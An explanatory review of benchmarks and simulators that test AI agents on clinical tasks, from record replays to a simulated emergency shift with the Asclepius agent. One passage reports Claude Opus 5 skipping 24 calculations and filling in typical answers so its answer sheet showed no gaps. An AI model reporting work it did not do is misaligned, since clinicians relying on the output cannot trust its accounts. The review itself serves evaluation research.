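Repeating a test helps find the tasks an agent solves only sometimes, which can look safe after one lucky run. Repetition helps less with tasks the agent always fails, because taking the majority answer from three runs would give the same wrong plan. A hospital would need to know which kinds of patient those tasks represent, but the 100 tasks cover 21 specialties, and some specialties have only one to three tasks, which is too few to tell.

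### A plan that contradicted the note

*PhysicianBench* includes the log of a failed run by Claude Opus 4.6. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her body made too little of the hormone cortisol. She had the secondary form, after long use of steroid eye drops and opioids. In this form, the adrenal glands lack the signal from the pituitary gland to make cortisol but still make aldosterone, which controls salt balance. In the primary form, the adrenal glands themselves fail and usually stop making aldosterone too. The patient had written to the clinic about fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat, and the agent had to review her treatment and write a plan.

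The problem list gave only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", so the agent looked for the cause. Several searches by diagnosis code returned nothing. The agent then opened a telephone call note, which recorded that the patient was diagnosed with secondary adrenal insufficiency in 2019 and that the eye drops and opioids were the cause. The agent called the note very informative.

The agent nevertheless stated in its plan that she most likely had the primary form. It based this mainly on a high level of renin, a kidney enzyme that rises when aldosterone is lacking, although one of its first searches had returned an aldosterone level that was not low. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that replaces aldosterone. She did not need the drug, which can cause low potassium, fluid overload and high blood pressure, and her blood pressure was already high.

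The plan also mentioned a cardiology referral, which the agent never ordered. PhysicianBench counts this as a failure to act and describes the referral as urgent. In the published excerpt, however, the plan calls for a referral only if her blood pressure remains poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so it is debatable whether the agent should have ordered it that day. The plan still created an open obligation, a follow-up that an earlier action makes necessary and that nobody has yet completed, and somebody would have to remember it in six weeks because it was recorded only in a text file.

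In this run the agent found the decisive information but did not use it. This fits the overall pattern for GPT-5.5, in which 10% of failed checkpoints concerned finding data, 43% clinical reasoning, 19% carrying out actions and 28% documentation. These shares depend partly on how many checkpoints of each type the developers wrote, and the agent may have failed some reasoning checkpoints because it never made a necessary search. When carrying out actions, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 most often failed by describing the right action in a note without creating the order. A related problem, the execution gap between a correct diagnosis and complete treatment, also appears in simulated emergency shifts.

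### When the record cannot settle the question

ClinEnv and PhysicianBench require the agent to produce a decision or a plan. *CliniCARE-Bench* also lets the agent answer that the record is insufficient. It applies each of 25 audit questions to 30 patients, and the agent must answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is "yes" if any value of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, in that period is at least 0.3 mg/dL or 50% above the patient's baseline. Answering "no" requires at least two values from those 48 hours with no such rise, because a single normal value may have missed the peak. If there is only one value and it is normal, the correct answer is "lack of data", and an agent that reports no injury has wrongly treated missing information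 as evidence that the patient is fine.

*CliniCARE-Bench* tested 16 systems, and all of them gave definite answers too readily. When the correct answer was one of the two indeterminate ones, they answered yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. When the record was sufficient, they declined to answer in only 7% to 17%. The most accurate system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, was right in 76.1% of all cases.

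In one case, a patient with liver cirrhosis was confused and had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected. Doctors check for infection by sampling the fluid with a needle, but the record contained no such sample. It was therefore impossible to tell from the record whether there had been an infection, and the correct answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them claimed that infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol identified that an important possible cause had not been investigated but still answered no. The three systems that chose "lack of data" met none of the requirements for a sound investigation, so nobody could have checked how they reached the correct answer.

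Across all cases, 5 to 15 percentage points of each system's accuracy came from correct answers reached through a prohibited shortcut, such as treating the time a procedure was ordered as the time it was performed.

Three AI systems produced the reference answers with access to the full scoring criteria, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. In a sample of 70 other cases, a clinician agreed with the reference answer 91% of the time, but those clinicians worked from the evidence that the AI systems had collected. If all three systems overlooked the same note, the clinician would probably have missed it too. One of the three systems was GPT-5.5, which also ranked first and graded parts of the other systems' work. The small differences among the top-ranked systems therefore mean little. The finding that systems gave definite answers too often is more convincing,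 because it held for every system and the excess was large in most.

### Scores from newer models

GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in PhysicianBench, dates from April 2026, and more capable models have been released since. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 tasks. In its October results, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57.3%, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each solved 50.7%, and Claude Opus 5 solved 32.0%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the results don't measure how reliably an agent solves the same task repeatedly (pass^k). With only 75 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is about 46% to 68%, and its lead could be due to chance.

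These scores cannot simply be added to the PhysicianBench series. None of the 75 tasks replays a patient's care: 50 are about medical images, and the rest are about data analysis, such as finding errors that the developers had planted in a database. The developers also dropped any category in which every agent solved every task, which keeps the benchmark hard but lowers the overall score. Still, the jump from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that PhysicianBench's figures from the spring underestimate what agents can do now.

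Liu and colleagues gave the agents 51 clinical calculations, once divided into five smaller tasks and once as a single large task. Claude Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in the smaller tasks and 27 in the large one. There, it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Its answer sheet had no gaps, so a reader would not have seen from it that any calculations had been skipped. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the large task among four helper agents and got all 51 right, so newer systems may avoid this failure, at least when the work is easy to divide.

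The software around the model, often called the harness, can also affect scores. PhysicianBench gave every model the same minimal harness of about 300 lines of code. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested models in their usual harness and in one designed for medical work. On 135 administrative tasks, the medical harness raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 25.2% to 48.1% on pass@3, which gives credit for success in any of three runs. Kimi K2.7 Code gained only three points. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, changing the harness while keeping the model made no clear difference to accuracy. A hospital's own agent could therefore do considerably better than the same model did in PhysicianBench, or about the same.

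### What stays fixed in a replay

Time does not advance in PhysicianBench. The adrenal task is set at 7 a.m. on 20 June 2022, and it was still 7 a.m. after the agent's 44th tool call. Only the agent's own entries change the record, so a blood test it orders never produces a result. Graders can check whether the agent ordered the right test, but not whether it would have looked for the result, noticed a missing sample or changed the plan.

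Cases in ClinEnv progress over time, but they always follow the real doctors' decisions. This makes the agent's task easier in one respect, because competent doctors keep correcting problems. It is also unfair to an agent whose different plan might have worked as well, because the agent must continue from the doctors' plan instead.

The agents also receive more prompting than they would on a ward. PhysicianBench's instructions set out the steps of each task, and ClinEnv identifies each decision point and gives the number of drugs, procedures or diagnoses to be chosen. An agent can therefore score well without having to notice that a decision is needed. In the potassium case, nobody would tell the agent on Monday evening that the vomiting required one new decision about medication. To test whether an agent would notice, researchers need a simulated patient whose condition changes with time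 and treatment.

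## Simulated patients whose condition changes during care

A simulated patient can get worse while the agent is still deciding what to do. The simulator supplies *T*, the rule that determines the patient's next state. For the woman with high potassium, it has to produce one potassium level for Tuesday if the agent stopped the spironolactone on Monday and another if the agent waited. How reliable those levels are depends on how the simulator produces them.

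### Where the next state comes from

The simplest way to simulate a changing patient is with a script, which lists a series of states and the conditions for moving between them. For example, the patient's blood pressure might fall if nobody has given fluids by the tenth minute. Every agent faces the same events, and a clinician can check the script line by line. This makes a script a fair test of whether agents take the expected steps, but it contains no response to a treatment that its author did not foresee.

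A language model can also play the patient and answer the agent's questions. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for general practice, simulates patients who differ in personality, language skills, recall and disorientation. A disoriented patient with poor recall may leave out important history unless the agent asks a specific question. Physicians audited a sample of complete runs for factual consistency, realism and fit with the assigned persona. Such an audit can support conclusions about how well an agent questions people, but a model that talks like a patient may still produce an implausible response to a drug.

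A physiological model calculates the patient's condition over time. For example, it might calculate potassium every hour from kidney function, diet and drugs, so it can respond to doses and delays that the case writer had not listed. *A Clinical Environment Simulator for Dynamic AI Evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "patient engine" that simulates disease progression and responses to treatment. Such a model can show how a delay affects the patient, provided its equations are right. The equations are hard to check because doctors rarely leave dangerous conditions untreated on purpose.

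In *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a simulator, DiagGym, on hospital records. It generates a result for any test the agent orders, which fills a gap in replays such as ClinEnv. On 863 real cases, its numerical results were much closer to the real distribution than those of DeepSeek-v3 in the same role (a distance of 0.128 against 1.336, where 0 is a perfect match). However, DiagGym's results varied less than real ones (a normalised variance of 3.46 against 5.31), so unusual values are probably too rare. DiagGym works from the patient's background, final diagnosis and earlier test results, and has no input for treatment given during the run. It could generate a plausible potassium value for Tuesday, but stopping the spironolactone on Monday would not affect that value.

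### Three ways to mishandle a change

Suppose the woman writes to the clinic on Monday evening that she has been vomiting. The agent may fail to notice, for instance by never opening the message. It may read the message and record the vomiting but still wait until the next day for the repeat sample, which is unsafe persistence. If she had written only that she felt slightly sick after breakfast, the agent might overreact by sending an ambulance.

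An outcome-based score is the same for an agent that never read the message and one that read it and kept to its plan. Telling them apart requires a log of what the agent saw, concluded and did. The difference matters because better alerts might help the first agent but would not help the second.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in a clinical simulator

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a commercial simulator for training clinicians. The four simulated patients were a woman with low blood sugar at home and three emergency patients, one each with pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure. BodyInteract's patients follow clinically vetted disease progressions and respond to treatment and delay.

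The agent followed each patient through screenshots and received lung sounds and scans as audio and video. It could talk to the patient, carry out examinations, switch on monitors, order tests, give treatment and call for help. Each case had a default limit of 20 minutes. The clock kept running while the agent worked out its next step, so the patient could deteriorate in the meantime.

Meincke and colleagues ran the agent 60 times on each case and compared it with 14,691 sessions from student accounts and with one emergency physician:

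| | Low blood sugar | Pneumonia | All three emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, agent | 100% | 88% | 95% |
| Completed, students | 95% | 78% | 89% |
| Average time, agent | 177 s | 443 s | 303 s |
| Average time, students | 285 s | 620 s | 484 s |
| Correct diagnosis, agent | 97% | 55% | 83% |
| Correct diagnosis, students | 91% | 94% | 84% |

The last column understates the agent's lead in completed cases, because 79% of the students' emergency sessions involved the stroke case, which was the easiest for them. If each case counts equally, the students' completion rate falls to about 75%.

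However, completing a case partly depended on skill with the software. The emergency physician, who had decades of experience, ran out of time on the heart failure case because most of it went to navigating unfamiliar menus. The agent didn't have this problem because a harness pressed the buttons for it. The agent's lead over students is therefore weak evidence that it was better at medicine.

Most of the agent's failures on the pneumonia case happened because it ran out of time. It also talked to patients less than students did, carrying out 22% of the recommended dialogue in the emergency cases, compared with 62% for students. In the two emergency cases that the physician completed, the agent's tests cost about $660 per session, compared with $346 for the physician's. Meincke and colleagues also say that the agent ordered fewer tests than students, but they had only final outcomes for the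 students, so this claim has little support.

### A man with pneumonia

Meincke and colleagues describe one randomly selected run of the pneumonia case in detail. The patient was a 58-year-old man with three days of chest pain, fever and cough. The agent suspected pneumonia and took his vital signs, which showed a temperature of 39°C, a heart rate of about 116 and an oxygen saturation of only 89%.

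The agent gave him oxygen through a nasal tube at 4 litres a minute and placed an intravenous line. His oxygen saturation barely changed, at about 90%, and his heart rate rose. The agent took this as a sign that his illness was getting worse and switched to a mask that delivers more oxygen.

The agent then listened to the patient's lungs and ordered a chest X-ray, a blood count and a test of the gases in his arterial blood. The results pointed to severe pneumonia, and the agent suspected early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. By then his heart rate had reached about 136 beats per minute. The agent gave him antibiotics, fluids, pain relief and a drug for the fever.

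His saturation rose to 100%, his breathing returned to normal and his temperature fell to 37.5°C, but his heart rate stayed dangerously high. The agent recognised that he had only partly improved and called a lung specialist. It had adapted twice, first by increasing the oxygen and then by asking for help. The call ended the simulation as a success, so the run does not show whether the agent would have kept watching his heart rate while waiting for the specialist.

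This was one of 53 successful runs out of 60. The agent did not follow a fixed routine, and its first ten actions matched the most common sequence in only five runs.

The low diagnostic score in this case is hard to interpret because the simulator accepted only pneumonia, but pneumonia can lead to sepsis and a patient can have both. At intervals, the researchers asked the agent to divide its confidence among four diagnoses. Between its first and last answers, the average probability for pneumonia fell from 64% to 47%, while sepsis rose from 10% to 45%. This shift was not necessarily an overreaction to the abnormal results.

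Meincke and colleagues also conclude that the agent was well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Part of their evidence is that whenever it gave the true diagnosis more than 60% confidence, that diagnosis was also its first choice. This has to be true, because every other diagnosis must then have less than 40%. A proper check would group all the answers, right or wrong, by the agent's confidence in its first choice.

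### How far should a new finding shift a judgement?

The pneumonia case has no agreed standard for how much the agent's opinion should have changed. Script concordance testing, a method from medical education, provides one. Test-takers read a description of a patient and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then receive a new finding and rate how much more or less likely it makes the proposal.

For the woman with high potassium, the proposal might be that her potassium really is high, and the new finding might be that red blood cells burst in the sample tube. Answers usually range from −2 (the finding makes the proposal much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and a panel of experienced clinicians answers the same question. If six of ten panel members choose −2, three choose −1 and one chooses 0, an answer of −2 earns full credit, −1 earns half and 0 earns a sixth. The score measures agreement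 with experts, who may disagree with each other.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) presents a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten international datasets. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents and senior physicians. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that overconfidence often made them do worse than senior residents.

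In ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy says the models gave too much weight to trivial details and also failed to update their conclusions when information about the patient changed. A general instruction to be more responsive to new findings could therefore reduce the second error but increase the first.

Script concordance tests cannot show whether an agent would notice a new finding, because the question presents it directly. They also cannot show whether an agent that revised its opinion would also change its orders. An agent might correctly answer that vomiting makes kidney failure more likely and still leave the blood test for the next day.

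Researchers at Mass General Brigham gave models cases in stages. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete, but they struggled at the open-ended start of a case. On a combined measure, Grok 4 and GPT-5 did best with 78% and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst with 64%, and newer models generally scored higher. A premature first opinion matters more when an agent has already acted on it.

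### Cases written for medical students

Standardised patients are trained actors who play the same case for every medical student while an examiner works through a checklist. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,638 of these teaching cases into a text-based benchmark called MedSP1000. The model under test plays the clinician. One simulated role plays the patient, and another reports examination findings and test results and moves the case to its next state.

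When the run ends, an LLM judge marks each rubric item as done or not done, with no partial credit. There are 24,602 items, about 15 per case. In one stroke case, GPT-5.5 made the right decision about a clot-dissolving drug but missed two items because it gave 20 mg of a blood pressure drug instead of 10 mg and did not document the patient's consent.

The seven models completed these shares of the rubric items:

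| Model | All items | Patient care | Practice-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 67.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 62.9% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6% | 63.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 51.5% | 55.6% | 27.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 40.0% | 47.9% | 17.1% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 39.5% | 44.6% | 19.0% |

Practice-based learning covers recognising one's own errors and the limits of one's knowledge. It is the published category closest to adapting a plan, but an agent can revise a treatment without admitting a mistake, or the reverse. The low scores suggest that models rarely acknowledge their errors or limits unprompted.

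A clearer failure occurred when Liang and colleagues had five copies of GPT-5.5 act as specialists and vote on each step. The patient was a two-year-old in intensive care with altered consciousness. At the seventh turn, three of the five voted to end the encounter on the grounds that the child was stable. The emergency and critical care specialists objected that the child had not received basic resuscitation. The majority vote ended the encounter, and the child never received fluids, a bedside glucose test, a blood gas test or naloxone, a drug that reverses opioids.

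The system as a whole had detected the danger but still did not change its plan. The voting rule was at fault in this case, since two of the five copies had requested the right treatment. Overall, voting made little difference, scoring 68.0% on a subset of 100 cases, compared with 67.1% for GPT-5.5 working alone.

In another case, GPT-5.5 took a detailed diet history from a pregnant woman but never told her how much fish to eat and did not answer her last two questions. It already had enough information to give concrete advice, so asking more questions would not have helped.

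Averaged across the models, scores were higher in emergency medicine (63.4%) than in primary care (47.8%). Liang and colleagues suggest that emergencies give clearer cues about what to do next. The potassium case begins in primary care, where a slightly worrying result may need action only because of a drug, a diet and a later message.

Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the converted cases and gave them an average of 4.78 out of 5. They also reviewed the completed runs, and 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5. This is good evidence that the simulation follows the teaching material, but not that real patients would respond the same way. A case moves on only when the teaching material allows it, which keeps the comparison between models fair but limits what the benchmark can show about an unusual plan or a long delay.

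### Failures between one stage of care and the next

An agent has to revise its work as a visit progresses, even when the patient's illness stays the same. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models take a patient through a simulated hospital. The model first acts as the triage nurse and chooses a department. It then acts as the specialist, questioning the patient, ordering tests and retrieving the results from the record. With those results, it either decides on a diagnosis and treatment or orders more tests. Notes in the record carry information from one stage to the next.

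GPT-5 scored 93% for completing this pathway and 75% for choosing the department. Its top five diagnoses included the correct one in only 47% of cases, so an agent can complete a visit without identifying the illness.

Weaker models often failed to reach the end of the visit. Llama 4 Scout, which scored 75% for completion, and GPT-OSS-120B were especially prone to reasoning in circles. Some models that reason at length got stuck this way so often that Zhu and colleagues excluded them. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes sent its tool requests in the wrong format. Other models concentrated on the immediate problem and lost track of the rest of the visit.

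GPT-5 ordered far more tests than the doctors in the original cases and used only 7% of the results. The score does not show whether it overlooked the other 93% or read them and reasonably set them aside. The difference would matter a great deal if, for example, one of the unused results showed rising potassium.

The simulated patients could be unreliable too. In one example, the record of a 72-year-old with a scalp lump listed an MRI and other scans as completed, but when the agent asked about them, the simulated patient, played by GPT-OSS-120B, said none had been done. The agent evidently found the scans in the record, because its next note described them in detail. The contradiction was unplanned, and a less careful agent might have ordered the scans again and lost marks.

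### Results from models since replaced

The BodyInteract and CP-Env results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the script concordance study is also from 2025. MedSP1000 is more recent and includes several models from April 2026, though these too now have successors. MedSP1000 tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and BodyInteract tested the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the cases and scoring differ too much to measure progress by comparing the two results. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the BodyInteract cases with a newer model.

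Reasoning loops and badly formatted tool requests are probably the failures most likely to have become less common since. The lack of conversation in BodyInteract may last longer, because an agent can complete those cases with very little conversation. In the case of the woman with high potassium, an agent that skips the conversation would not learn about the salt substitute.

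## A simulated emergency department shift with competing patients

The agents in BodyInteract and MedSP1000 treated one patient at a time. A doctor in an emergency department may have several patients in beds and more in the waiting room, and any of them can get worse while the doctor is busy with another. In March 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed the Clinical Environment Simulator (CES) in *Nature Medicine* to test agents under these conditions. In September 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School reported results from a working version in which an agent ran whole shifts. The agent usually found the right diagnosis, but patients often left the department without part of their treatment.

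### A six-hour shift with one doctor

Alongside the simulated patients, CES runs a hospital engine that tracks beds, staff and equipment. An order for one patient can therefore delay another patient's care, for example when both need the only CT scanner.

A shift in the working version lasts six hours, divided into 72 five-minute turns. Twelve patients arrive at different times. The department has four beds, six nurses, one laboratory analyser and one machine for each type of scan. The agent is the only doctor, but it can call on 14 specialists, who take 10 to 20 minutes to respond. If all twelve patients need a bed, each can have one for two hours on average.

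Every action takes time. A full history and examination takes 10 minutes of the doctor's time, and giving most drugs takes 5 minutes of a nurse's. A basic blood panel takes 30 minutes and an MRI scan takes 40. If the woman with high potassium came to this department on Monday night, the agent would wait 30 minutes for her new potassium result while other patients needed attention.

The patients come from de-identified emergency records, and each has one of three levels of severity. Mild cases never deteriorate. Moderate cases, such as pneumonia, have a hidden deadline between 90 and 120 minutes, and severe cases, such as shock from blood loss, have one between 30 and 60 minutes. If the agent has not completed the required treatment by then, the patient's vital signs start to worsen. A severe patient may eventually need resuscitation, which occupies the doctor for another 20 to 30 minutes.

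The agent can't see these thresholds, and vital signs only fluctuate around their starting values until a threshold passes. It has to judge the danger from the patient's history, examination and first readings. Waiting for confirmation can be dangerous. An examination, a basic blood panel and a drug take 45 minutes in sequence, which is too long for some severe patients. Examining another patient first extends this to 55 minutes.

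The simulated shift is easier than a real one partly because the clock moves only when the agent ends a turn. Patients therefore cannot deteriorate while the agent works out its next step, whereas they could in BodyInteract. This probably matters little, because the agent needed about 78 minutes of real time per shift, or roughly one minute per turn.

The other feature, which matters more for a test of competing priorities, is that the software assesses each patient's urgency on arrival and allocates beds, staff and equipment accordingly. The agent mainly decides where to direct its own attention and what to order. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, 2026) describes a system for crowded outpatient departments that takes on more of this work, reassessing patients every five minutes in case their urgency has changed. The CES scores do not measure whether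 an agent would notice that a waiting patient's priority was too low.

### Right diagnoses and missing treatments

The baseline agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with 17 tools and a hand-written operating manual. The tools let it read the patient board, examine patients, place orders and move the clock forward. The agent worked through ten shifts with 120 patients in total.

GPT-4.1 then used an answer key to grade each patient's care from 1 to 5 on four measures. The baseline agent averaged 4.39 for diagnosis and 4.52 for disposition (sending the patient to a suitable place, such as home, a ward or the operating room). It averaged only 2.94 for critical actions (the share of required steps it completed) and 3.34 for timeliness, which depends on completing them before the hidden threshold.

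The researchers call this pattern the execution gap. For instance, an agent may recognise dangerously high potassium and admit the patient to the right ward without giving the drug that protects the heart.

The gap was present even without the tools and manual, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 4.22 for diagnosis but 2.69 for critical actions and 2.65 for timeliness. Adding the tools and manual improved timeliness much more than completeness.

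The diagnosis score of 4.39 and the critical-action score of 2.94 cannot be compared directly, however, because the two scales work differently. A diagnosis that identifies the right organ system but is too vague earns 3 points, whereas the critical-action score is based on a list of required steps. The grading rules do not specify whether that score rises evenly with the share of steps completed, but if it does, 2.94 means that the agent completed about half of them. A patient with any required step missing can score at most 3 for timeliness, so some of the low timeliness scores may come from agents that acted quickly but missed a step.

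### How the researchers counted the failures

The researchers also counted three specific failures in the logs, which is more informative than comparing the scores.

The researchers first checked whether the agent followed its instructions less as the shift went on. The manual told the agent to treat patients before sending them on, so the researchers counted patients who left the department after one treatment order or none. The share rose from 16% of patients in the first two hours of the shift to 57% in the last two.

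The care of a patient who needs only one drug would count as a violation even if it was correct, so the 57% is not a rate of harmful omissions. The rise may occur because the agent loses track of the manual as its context fills with orders and results, or because it hurries when patients have accumulated and the shift is about to end. The researchers argue that the mix of patients and the length of the queue cannot explain why one version of the agent declined more than another, because every version received the same patients in the same order. That is convincing for the mix of patients but less so for the queue, which depends partly on how quickly the agent dealt with earlier arrivals. Having a fresh copy of the agent take over after four hours would help to separate the effect of a full context from the effect of hurrying.

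The researchers counted treatment as incomplete when the agent diagnosed a patient correctly but gave no treatment specific to the disease. The rate was 19%. This is the clearest evidence of an execution gap, because every patient counted had a correct diagnosis and the count does not depend on comparing two scales.

The third count compared the timeliness of care for "severe" patients and the rest. The researchers defined "severe" as the 20 patients whose care by the baseline agent had received an overall rating of 2 or less from the LLM judge, rather than using the simulator's own severity levels. These patients scored 1.13 points lower on timeliness. Because they were chosen for their poor overall ratings, their low timeliness scores partly follow from the definition, and the difference does not establish that the sickest patients waited longest.

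### A patient with an open leg fracture

One patient arrived in shock from blood loss, with an open leg fracture that had damaged a major artery. The baseline agent identified both injuries and sent the patient to the operating room. It also gave antibiotics and pain relief and had the leg splinted.

It also left out tetanus protection, early tranexamic acid (which helps blood clots hold) and resuscitation aimed at stopping the bleeding. The patient's blood pressure kept falling before the transfer. Checking only the diagnosis and destination would have revealed little wrong.

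The researchers tested Asclepius, their improved version of the agent, on the same patient. It reached the same diagnosis and chose the same destination, but a second component compared the orders with a standard treatment plan for open fractures and flagged the three omissions. The main agent then added the missing orders, and the patient received five of the six required interventions before surgery.

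Similar omissions occurred in patients with very different illnesses. The baseline agent admitted one patient, who had advanced bladder cancer and probable sepsis from a urinary infection, without antibiotics. For a patient with atrial flutter, a fast abnormal heart rhythm, it ordered fluids and a blood thinner but nothing to slow the heart. That patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 beats per minute, and oxygen saturation fell from 95% to 86%.

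In another case, the agent attributed a patient's confusion to abnormal kidney values and never ordered a heart tracing, so it missed a heart attack. A checklist of treatments for kidney disease would not have helped, because the diagnosis was wrong.

The researchers chose these cases to show Asclepius correcting a failure, so we can't tell from them how often it corrects failures or introduces new mistakes.

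### A rewritten manual, a treatment library and three subagents

Asclepius adds three things to the baseline agent. One is a manual that changes between shifts. A separate AI agent, called the proposer, read the logs from six shifts, looked for failures that recurred across patients, and revised the manual. The baseline agent, now using the revised manual, then worked the same six shifts again. After ten rounds, the researchers chose the seventh revision because it had the best overall score. With the tenth, the agent completed slightly more critical actions but was worse at diagnosis and disposition.

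The chosen manual required the agent to check seven categories of treatment before sending a patient on. It also had 13 new entries for conditions such as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The original manual already contained a seven-category check and a checklist to complete before each patient left, so at least some of the baseline agent's omissions happened despite an instruction. Others may have come from the manual itself, since one of the proposer's revisions replaced a preventive dose of a blood thinner with the dose needed for treatment.

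The second addition is a library of treatment plans for dangerous conditions, which the researchers compiled by hand. The agent can look up a plan there instead of relying on the model's memory.

The third is a set of three subagents, separate agents with narrower tasks and their own contexts. One decides which patient needs attention next, one considers possible diagnoses, and one checks whether treatment is complete. The subagents can place orders themselves. When the researchers limited them to giving advice, the critical-action score was 3.41 instead of 3.67. The main agent then had to restate their recommendations as orders, and the ordering software sometimes failed to match its wording to an item in the catalogue. Part of the execution gap can therefore come from failures in turning a correct decision into an order the software recognizes.

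The additions did not require much more computing during a shift. Asclepius made 433 language model calls per shift, compared with 359 for the baseline agent, and took 118 minutes instead of 78.

### Results on familiar and new patients

The proposer had developed the manual on six of the ten shifts, so improvement on those shifts might not carry over to other patients. The remaining four shifts, with 48 patients, provide the fairer test:

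| Measure | Baseline, all 120 patients | Asclepius, all 120 patients | Baseline, 48 new patients | Asclepius, 48 new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4.39 | 4.38 | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| Critical actions | 2.94 | 3.67 | 2.90 | 3.54 |
| Timeliness | 3.34 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 3.69 |
| Disposition | 4.52 | 4.54 | 4.42 | 4.33 |
| Average of the four | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.78 | 3.97 |

Across all ten shifts, the gains in critical actions and timeliness were statistically significant. Among the new patients, critical actions improved significantly (p = 0.024), but timeliness and the overall average did not. With only 48 patients, the test could easily have missed a real improvement in timeliness. The overall gain was 0.19 points on the new shifts, about half the 0.36 points on the shifts used for development, which suggests that the manual was partly fitted to the earlier patients.

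The researchers report gains in critical actions of 25% overall and 22% for new patients, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1. If the scale is linear, the share of required steps that new patients received rose from about 48% to about 64%, so roughly a third of the steps were still missing.

### Which additions helped

The researchers also tested each addition separately. The three failure counts below cover all ten shifts, and the last two columns cover only the new patients:

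| Version | Left after at most one treatment order, early → late in shift | Correct diagnosis, no specific treatment | Timeliness gap for "severe" patients | Critical actions, new patients | Average score, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% → 57% | 19% | 1.13 | 2.90 | 3.78 |
| With library | 10% → 28% | 14% | 1.10 | 3.13 | 3.91 |
| With subagents | 13% → 29% | 20% | 0.98 | 3.35 | 3.97 |
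| With rewritten manual | 7% → 39% | 7% | 0.94 | 3.04 | 3.82 |
| Asclepius | 10% → 12% | 9% | 0.23 | 3.54 | 3.97 |

Asclepius almost stopped adherence from declining during the shift. The library and the subagents each roughly halved the late rate when used alone. The library did so without dividing the agent's work into separate contexts, so an overfull context is probably not the whole explanation for the decline.

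Chance seems to explain little of the timeliness gap's fall to 0.23. Some of the 20 "severe" patients presumably did badly in the baseline run by chance, so the gap would probably shrink in any new run. But it stayed near 1 in the three versions with a single addition, which were also new runs with the same patients. The "severe" group is still a poor guide to medical severity.

The manual helped much more on the shifts used to develop it than with new patients. Used alone, it significantly improved critical actions and timeliness across all ten shifts, but it barely changed either for the new patients. Adding it to the library and subagents raised the average score for new patients by only 0.02 (p = 0.88). These results provide little evidence that a hospital's agent could learn from its own shifts.

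The researchers conclude that the three failures are linked and that large improvements on every count require all three additions. The evidence is mixed. The full system did best on two counts, but the rewritten manual alone left fewer patients untreated. The subagents alone matched the full system's average score for new patients, although they scored slightly below the baseline on the other six shifts. The researchers published counts for each addition alone and for all three together, but not for any pair, so two additions might have been enough.

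### How far to trust the improvement

Each version worked each shift only once. An agent can behave differently when it repeats a task, as GPT-5.5 did in PhysicianBench, and the statistical tests here account for differences between patients and shifts but not between repeated runs. The critical-action score rose on all ten shifts, which is somewhat reassuring. But if a rise and a fall were equally likely, the score would rise on all four new shifts by chance one time in 16. Running each shift several times would give a much better estimate.

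Language models did all the grading, and GPT-4.1 both graded the care and generated the patients' vital signs and test results. If it was wrong about how a drug works, the same mistake could affect both the simulated patient and the grade. The researchers therefore had four other models, including one from Google and two from Anthropic, grade the runs again. Their grades all showed a gain in critical actions, between 0.65 and 0.76 points. The gain is thus unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4.1's grading, but the other models graded the same single runs with the same simulated patients.

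In an earlier check of the simulator, a human rater who did not know the automated scores graded 48 patient encounters and agreed closely with the LLM judge. No clinician graded the Asclepius runs this way, so it is unknown whether the judge is equally reliable for an agent whose instructions were selected to raise its scores.

The grading rules also favour an agent that orders more. They reward required treatments and have no separate deduction for unnecessary ones, although dangerous management can lower the diagnosis score. Asclepius checks seven categories of treatment before letting a patient go, which should reduce omissions but could lead it to order unnecessary drugs. Counting unnecessary orders would show whether that happened.

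The simulator and the remedy come from the same group: Pranav Rajpurkar, whose laboratory released the Asclepius code, also co-wrote the *Nature Medicine* proposal. This is common for a new benchmark, and others can use the published code to check the work. But people who know how a simulator assigns scores can unintentionally tailor an agent to it, so a test by another group, preferably in a different simulator, would be stronger evidence.

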